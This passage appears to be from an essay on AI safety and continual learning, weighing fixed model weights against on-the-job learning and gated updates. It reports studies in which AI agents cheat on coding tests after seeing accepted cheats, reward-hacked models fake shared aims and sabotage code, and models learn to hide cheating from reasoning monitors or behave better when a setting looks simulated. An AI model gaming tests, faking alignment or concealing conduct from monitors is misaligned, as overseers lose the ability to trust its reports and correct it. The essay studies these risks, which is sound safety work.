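Luna's 44% is much higher than its 7% when working alone, probably because the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents with nothing else to look at, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence.

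Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. A warning from an honest teammate worked well before the system had accepted a cheat, but much less well afterwards.

An evaluator who tested Luna alone might have concluded that it rarely cheats, then seen it cheat nearly every time in a customer's team of agents. Steps 1 and 2 of the safety case would have held, but the test would have missed the conditions that led to the cheating. Vaid recommends letting models see other agents' graded work during evaluations. That would help with this influence, but a real workplace has many others. Not every model has this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw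 an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. It is uncertain how often this would happen among agents that pay invoices. A plausible equivalent is a shared payment log showing that one agent skipped an approval and the payment still went through.

The experiments also give some support to keeping weights fixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting a new session removed most of the habit. The habit might have lasted if the developer had trained the model on the accepted work, though Vaid calls this an open problem.

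In other cases, a model's notes may spread mistakes. If a clerk's model writes down that small price differences don't need approval, every later session will start with that mistake. A file that many agents share can also pass a bad idea to all of them. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives the example of Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on X. It describes this as a chance trait that spread during deployment, and warns that tests before release might never reveal such traits because the model doesn't have them yet.

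In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues count context and saved notes as forms of continual learning already in wide use. On this view, evaluators test today's products only at their starting point. They could add invented notes to a test, but it is hard to invent months of notes in which each entry results from what the model did earlier.

### Bad habits from practice

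Finishing all learning before release also doesn't ensure that a model learned the right things. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began doing things that no grader had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious people and trying to sabotage code.

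Ordinary safety training, which uses chat-like conversations, made the model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating helped, as did making the safety training more varied. A third remedy, "inoculation prompting", was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misconduct. Presumably a model that has permission to cheat doesn't learn to think of itself as something that breaks rules.

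Penalising a model for cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Vaid cites an experiment in which developers added a monitor that read a model's reasoning and lowered its reward when it planned to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. In later work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), models learned to hide their cheating when only their final actions were penalised, including on tasks they had never practised. A model that is not caught cheating in training could therefore be honest, or it could have learned what the monitor looks for.

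Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Practice in simulated workplaces might make a model better at telling simulations from real work. Working in thousands of replicas gives it many chances to learn their signs, such as a small mailbox or pages that load instantly. It could then follow approval rules more carefully in offices that look simulated than in others. Tests in similar replicas would not reveal this difference, and it would remain after release because the model's weights are fixed. More realistic simulations would help, as would comparing the model's behavior in tests with records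 of its real work.

A rare fault also becomes common when every deployment runs an identical copy. Suppose a model pays an invoice without approval once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). If 10 million deployments each did 100 tasks a day, the fault would occur 100,000 times a day. If each copy learned separately on the job, the faults would vary more, and some would affect only one employer. But with identical copies, the developer has 100,000 chances a day to notice the fault and can fix it everywhere with one correction, while a fault found only in one employer's model could last for years.

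Most of these objections also apply to learning on the job. A model that learns at work also reads its colleagues' messages, and it can learn to cheat from live rewards, as Cursor's coding model did. Finishing training before release at least lets the developer inspect it and leaves time to look for faults.

### Testing each update before release

A developer could take a middle course between never changing a model's weights and changing them with every task. It could collect experience from many workplaces, train a new version on it, test that version and only then release it. Customers would always use a fixed, tested model, and the developer could return to the previous version if the new one misbehaved. Cursor already does this about every five hours for one product. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that laboratories might keep a continually learning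 model in-house and release tested snapshots of it. It also suggests giving the model a little training in good character before each update.

These gated updates keep all five steps of the safety case, as long as the tests are good enough. But good results for one version don't show that the next is safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues that testing a model only by its answers can't guarantee how it will behave after further training. In its experiments, small language models deliberately built to show this passed standard safety tests, but after a single training step on harmless data, they answered harmful questions, revealed information they were supposed to have forgotten, and lied. Such models are unlikely to arise by accident, but they show that a developer has to repeat the full tests after each update, however harmless the new data looks.

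Small faults might also build up. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* sets out the hypothesis that an aligned system will usually become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep only those that look good on imperfect tests. The argument relies on an analogy with heat, which spreads out because there are far more ways for it to be scattered than concentrated. The analogy isn't evidence about AI, but a simple calculation shows why the number of updates could matter.

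Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, and tests catch 90% of such faults. Then one update in 1,000 lets a fault through. With monthly updates, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is 1 − 0.999^12, or about 1.2%. With an update every five hours (about 1,750 a year), the chance is 1 − 0.999^1750, or about 83%. Small updates are probably less risky than large ones, so this exaggerates the difference. Frequent updates also allow faster repairs. But a developer that updates more often needs either better tests or a limit on how much each update can change.

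Central updates also don't help a system learn one employer's preferences if notes can't convey them. Each customer would then need a separate version with its own tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues think it is impossible to test a general-purpose system fully after each thing it learns from each user.

One proposal is to test how a model learns. Evaluators would put it through a long series of simulated interactions, pausing the learning at intervals to measure what had changed. The simulated workplaces that laboratories build for practice could serve this purpose too. An evaluator could let a model learn for six simulated months in an accounts office where managers reward speed, then check whether it still asks for approval. The results might not predict every real office, because a small difference in early experience could lead to very different conduct later. Developers could reduce this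 risk by limiting how far a model can change and building in a way to pause or reverse its learning.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several other safeguards, including logging what a model learned and keeping the parts that learn separate from the parts that hold safety behaviour. It also hopes researchers will be able to check whether the mechanisms behind a model's refusals survive each update. It says none of these safeguards is fully developed.

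Learning after release could have safety benefits too. If a fixed model keeps sending confidential files to the wrong people, a customer may have to wait for the next version to fix it, while a model that learns on the job could stop after one correction. If the model stored its lessons as readable text, monitors could also inspect them. These benefits depend on the model learning good conduct as easily as it learns skills, and nobody has shown that it does.

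### What a laboratory would give up

How much is lost by keeping a model's weights fixed depends on how well context and notes can substitute for further training. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a plausible argument that they will be enough. A frozen model with a long context and good retrieval might do any practical job without learning as people do, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

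If this is right, a laboratory would lose little by not updating a model's weights for most office jobs. It would lose more where the work depends on taste, and possibly a great deal in research. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that language models can invent whole new fields of knowledge. If they can, he argues, they will need to update their weights, because centuries of new ideas won't fit usefully into a context window.

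If models' weights did not change on the job, practice before release would also be more valuable. Models would have to rely on notes, long contexts or people for whatever that practice left out, so laboratories would have reason to simulate rarer skills and to put more effort into teaching models to find and follow local rules.

Competition makes it hard for one company to keep up this restraint alone. Customers notice when a model repeats a mistake they have corrected, and may switch to a rival whose model retains corrections. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will offer the public models whose weights can change without limit, but expects openly available models of this kind to appear once continual learning is widespread. If those models are much better at their jobs, the large laboratories may feel they have to follow.

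Amodei (2026) has since argued for restraint more generally. *We Must Pace the Frontier* warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and says developers must slow down the improvement of their models. Developers might find continual learning fairly easy to give up as part of an agreement to slow down, at least while context and notes work nearly as well. Giving it up would become much harder if a rival showed that learning on the job was worth billions of dollars a year.

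A treaty would also need a workable definition. Inspectors could detect any change to a model's weights by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights in use with one taken during evaluation. But a company that releases a new version every five hours could pass that check with almost no testing, so the treaty would have to specify which tests must come before each release. Inspectors would have little chance of checking open models that people train further on their own machines.

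The largest gap in a rule about released models might be inside the laboratories, where the rule wouldn't apply. A company could sell only fixed models and still let the models it uses for its own AI research learn continuously. Continuous learning could give the greatest advantage there, and outsiders see least of that work.
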